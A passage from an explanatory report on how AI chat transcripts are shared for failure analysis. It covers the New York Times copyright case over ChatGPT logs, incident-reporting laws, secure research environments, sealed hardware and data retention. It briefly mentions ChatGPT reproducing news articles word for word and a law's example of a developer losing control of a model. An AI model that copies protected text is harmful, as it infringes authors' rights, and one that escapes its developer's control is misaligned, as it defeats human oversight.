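The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI models, and other news publishers later joined the case. Among other things, they claimed that ChatGPT repeats their articles word for word, which OpenAI says it trains its models not to do. The publishers needed transcripts to measure how often ChatGPT did this.

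The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides settled on 20 million, and OpenAI began removing identifying details from them. In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations related to their articles. On 10 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million.

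OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers themselves had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006%, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, were likely to be relevant. OpenAI also argued that removing names "is insufficient on its own to guarantee anonymity". It cited the AOL search data of 2006, in which two Times reporters had identified a user.

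The publishers replied that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. They also pointed out that Anthropic had handed over five million records in another copyright case, though OpenAI noted that Anthropic had volunteered them.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that users had adequate protection from the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the publishers could do with the chats. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied, under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

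OpenAI was right that removing names doesn't make chats anonymous, and later studies of AI agents have strengthened its case. But the same argument applies to the prompts its contractors read. The company could reply that it controls the contractors and chooses what they see, whereas the publishers are its opponents in court. That distinction is reasonable, but it relies on trust in OpenAI rather than on the filter.

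Its proposal to search first also had a weakness, because a search finds only what its designer thought to look for, and the party accused of the failure would have run the search. The publishers could calculate a rate without reading 20 million private chats, but they needed a way to check that the search had missed nothing.

The publishers then disputed the filtering. They allege that OpenAI made billions of redactions that hid the names of news outlets and reporters and made the chats harder to search, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. If so, the filter removed some of the best evidence of the failure. News articles contain many names, and if software replaces one in the middle of a copied sentence, a search for exact matches may find only two short fragments or nothing.

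The published failure rates are very low. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' experts calculated rates of 0.00011% or less, so the two sides' search results roughly agree. But if the searches did not allow for replaced names, the true rate could be higher.

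In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that when OpenAI persuaded them to accept the sample of 20 million conversations, it already had searchable stores of conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI accuses them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

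On 4 September both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. When PPC Land reported on these requests, the court had not yet ruled on the alleged destruction of evidence or set a date for oral argument. The publishers are not yet asking for judgment against OpenAI over what ChatGPT wrote, because they say the dispute over evidence must be resolved first.

### What governments ask for

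New laws require developers to report some AI failures to the authorities, but mostly as descriptions rather than transcripts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

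The report must give:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model

California's law doesn't require the reports to include a transcript. It exempts them from the state's public records law, although the office that receives them may share them with other parts of government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar facts within 72 hours.

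These laws concern disasters. In California, an incident qualifies if, for example, a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt, or if a catastrophic risk becomes reality. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Quill's wrong dose would not qualify even if the boy became seriously ill.

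An AI conversation failure might qualify as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, which includes serious harm to one person's health. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must send the EU's AI Office "relevant information" about such incidents without undue delay, and Article 78 requires officials to keep it confidential. The Act doesn't list what the information must include.

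A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers who follow it have to explain the chain of events and describe the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs that contributed to those outputs. A developer could hardly do this without examining the transcript, but doesn't have to attach it. The regulator has to trust the developer's account or ask for more, much like a drug safety office that receives a doctor's summary.

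### Bringing the analysis to the transcripts

A *secure research environment* is a controlled system where approved people analyse data that they cannot take away. OpenSAFELY, which researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built in 2020 to study Covid-19, does this with the family doctors' records of most people in England. A study goes through these steps:

1. NHS England, which is responsible for the service, approves the project.
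2. The researcher writes code for the analysis and tests it on invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
3. The system runs the code on the real records, which stay in the data centres of the companies that supply doctors' software. The researcher never sees an individual patient's record.
4. The researcher looks at the resulting tables and charts on a secure server, and asks to release the ones needed for publication.
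5. Trained checkers look for small numbers and anything else that might expose a patient. Only the results they approve leave the system.

OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the code that researchers run, so outsiders can see if someone used the records for another purpose. Patients still have to trust the software companies, the few staff who maintain the system, and the checkers, but they need to trust researchers much less than if researchers received copies of the records.

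With this approach, an outside researcher could write code that replays 1,000 known failures with and without mention of the user's job, and get back only the two failure rates. The researcher would learn whether the job mattered without reading about anyone's patients. Similarly, the publishers and OpenAI could each have run a search on the unredacted conversations and received only the matching passages.

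For replays, the environment would need a copy of the developer's model. If the developer also ran it, researchers would have to trust the developer not to leave out embarrassing conversations. An independent host would reduce that problem but would give one more organisation access to the chats.

Results alone, like group counts, can't confirm that a reply was wrong, so some secure environments let approved people read individual records on a locked-down computer that blocks copying. This prevents researchers from taking transcripts away in bulk, but they could still recognise someone they know, such as a neighbour. Checking what leaves the system is also harder, because an identifying remark in a quotation is much harder to spot than a count of three in a table.

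### Sealed hardware

Some processors can keep data secret even from the company that owns the computer. They encrypt the contents of memory and issue a signed statement of exactly which program is running. A user's device can then withhold its data from any other program.

Google announced an analysis system of this kind, Provably Private Insights, in October 2025. It has used the system to learn how people use Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that records and transcribes speech. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs on sealed hardware, releases the decryption key only to a program on that list.

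Inside the sealed system, a language model assigns each transcript to a category, such as a meeting or a reminder. Another program counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise to make the counts differentially private. Only the noisy counts leave the system, and no Google employee reads a transcript.

Users now have to trust the chip makers rather than trust Google's staff to follow a policy. They also depend on outside experts to inspect the programs Google has published, because a program can match the published version and still contain a mistake that leaks data.

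The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, but the company that owns the computer has that access.

Sealed hardware would add less protection to most chatbots than to a phone app. A recording starts on the user's phone, so Google never has to hold a readable copy. A chatbot's developer normally receives the conversation in readable form to answer it, and often stores it. Analysing it in a sealed system would keep more people from reading it, but the developer would still have the original. To prevent that, the developer would have to run the chatbot itself on sealed hardware, and then its engineers couldn't open a failed conversation unless the user sent it to them.

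### Levels of access

The ways of giving someone access to a conversation fall into roughly five levels.

| Level | What the person gets | What they can diagnose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | An edited transcript that anyone can read | Whatever survived the editing | Nobody can withdraw it |
| Summaries | Descriptions and counts of groups | Common failures and their rough frequency | No way to confirm or replay a failure |
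| Restricted analysis | Results of approved code | Frequency, and any cause that replays can test | Unexpected failures are easy to miss |
| Named reviewers | Full text on a monitored system | Nearly everything in the record | A reviewer may recognise someone |
| Full access with the user's consent | Full text, and a chance to ask the user questions | The most, including what happened after the chat | Other people in the chat have not agreed |

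Some failed conversations contain nothing personal, so even releasing them publicly can be safe. When only named reviewers have access, privacy depends heavily on safeguards such as recording who opened which conversation and having someone read that record.

One investigation can also use several levels of access. Counts might show that the chatbot often changes its answer about children's doses, and approved code could replay those conversations to find what triggers the change. A single reviewer with medical training could read a few of them to confirm that the final doses were wrong. That would expose perhaps ten users' conversations to one person, instead of exposing thousands of users' conversations to hundreds of contractors.

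### Deleted evidence

All these levels require the transcript to still exist. OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. If someone encountered Anthropic's routing fault on 5 August 2025 and deleted the chat that day, the company could have erased it by 4 September, while it was still investigating the fault.

A fixed retention limit for all chats would lose even more. Suppose a developer deletes every conversation after 30 days, and a failure that occurs at a steady rate goes unnoticed for 90. Engineers could examine only the latest third of the cases. They would no longer have the earliest ones, which would show which day's change caused the failure.

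The developer could keep some evidence for longer than the conversations. Daily counts of possible failures would show when the failure started, and a shortened transcript could still reproduce it. Under the EDPB's approach, the shortened transcript may remain personal data for the developer while the original exists, and may become anonymous once the developer deletes the original and can no longer link the two. But engineers could then no longer check the shortened transcript against the original. The EU's code of practice asks developers to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

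Keeping whole conversations longer makes them available to courts and hackers as well as engineers. During the copyright case, the Times asked the court to make OpenAI keep all user conversations indefinitely, including deleted ones. OpenAI had to preserve deleted chats for several months in 2025 before the court lifted the requirement. The publishers still allege that OpenAI deleted or replaced millions of conversations chosen for the sample. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers want OpenAI to retrieve potentially millions of deleted chats. Users who deleted their chats probably didn't expect that a newspaper's lawyers might later ask to read them.
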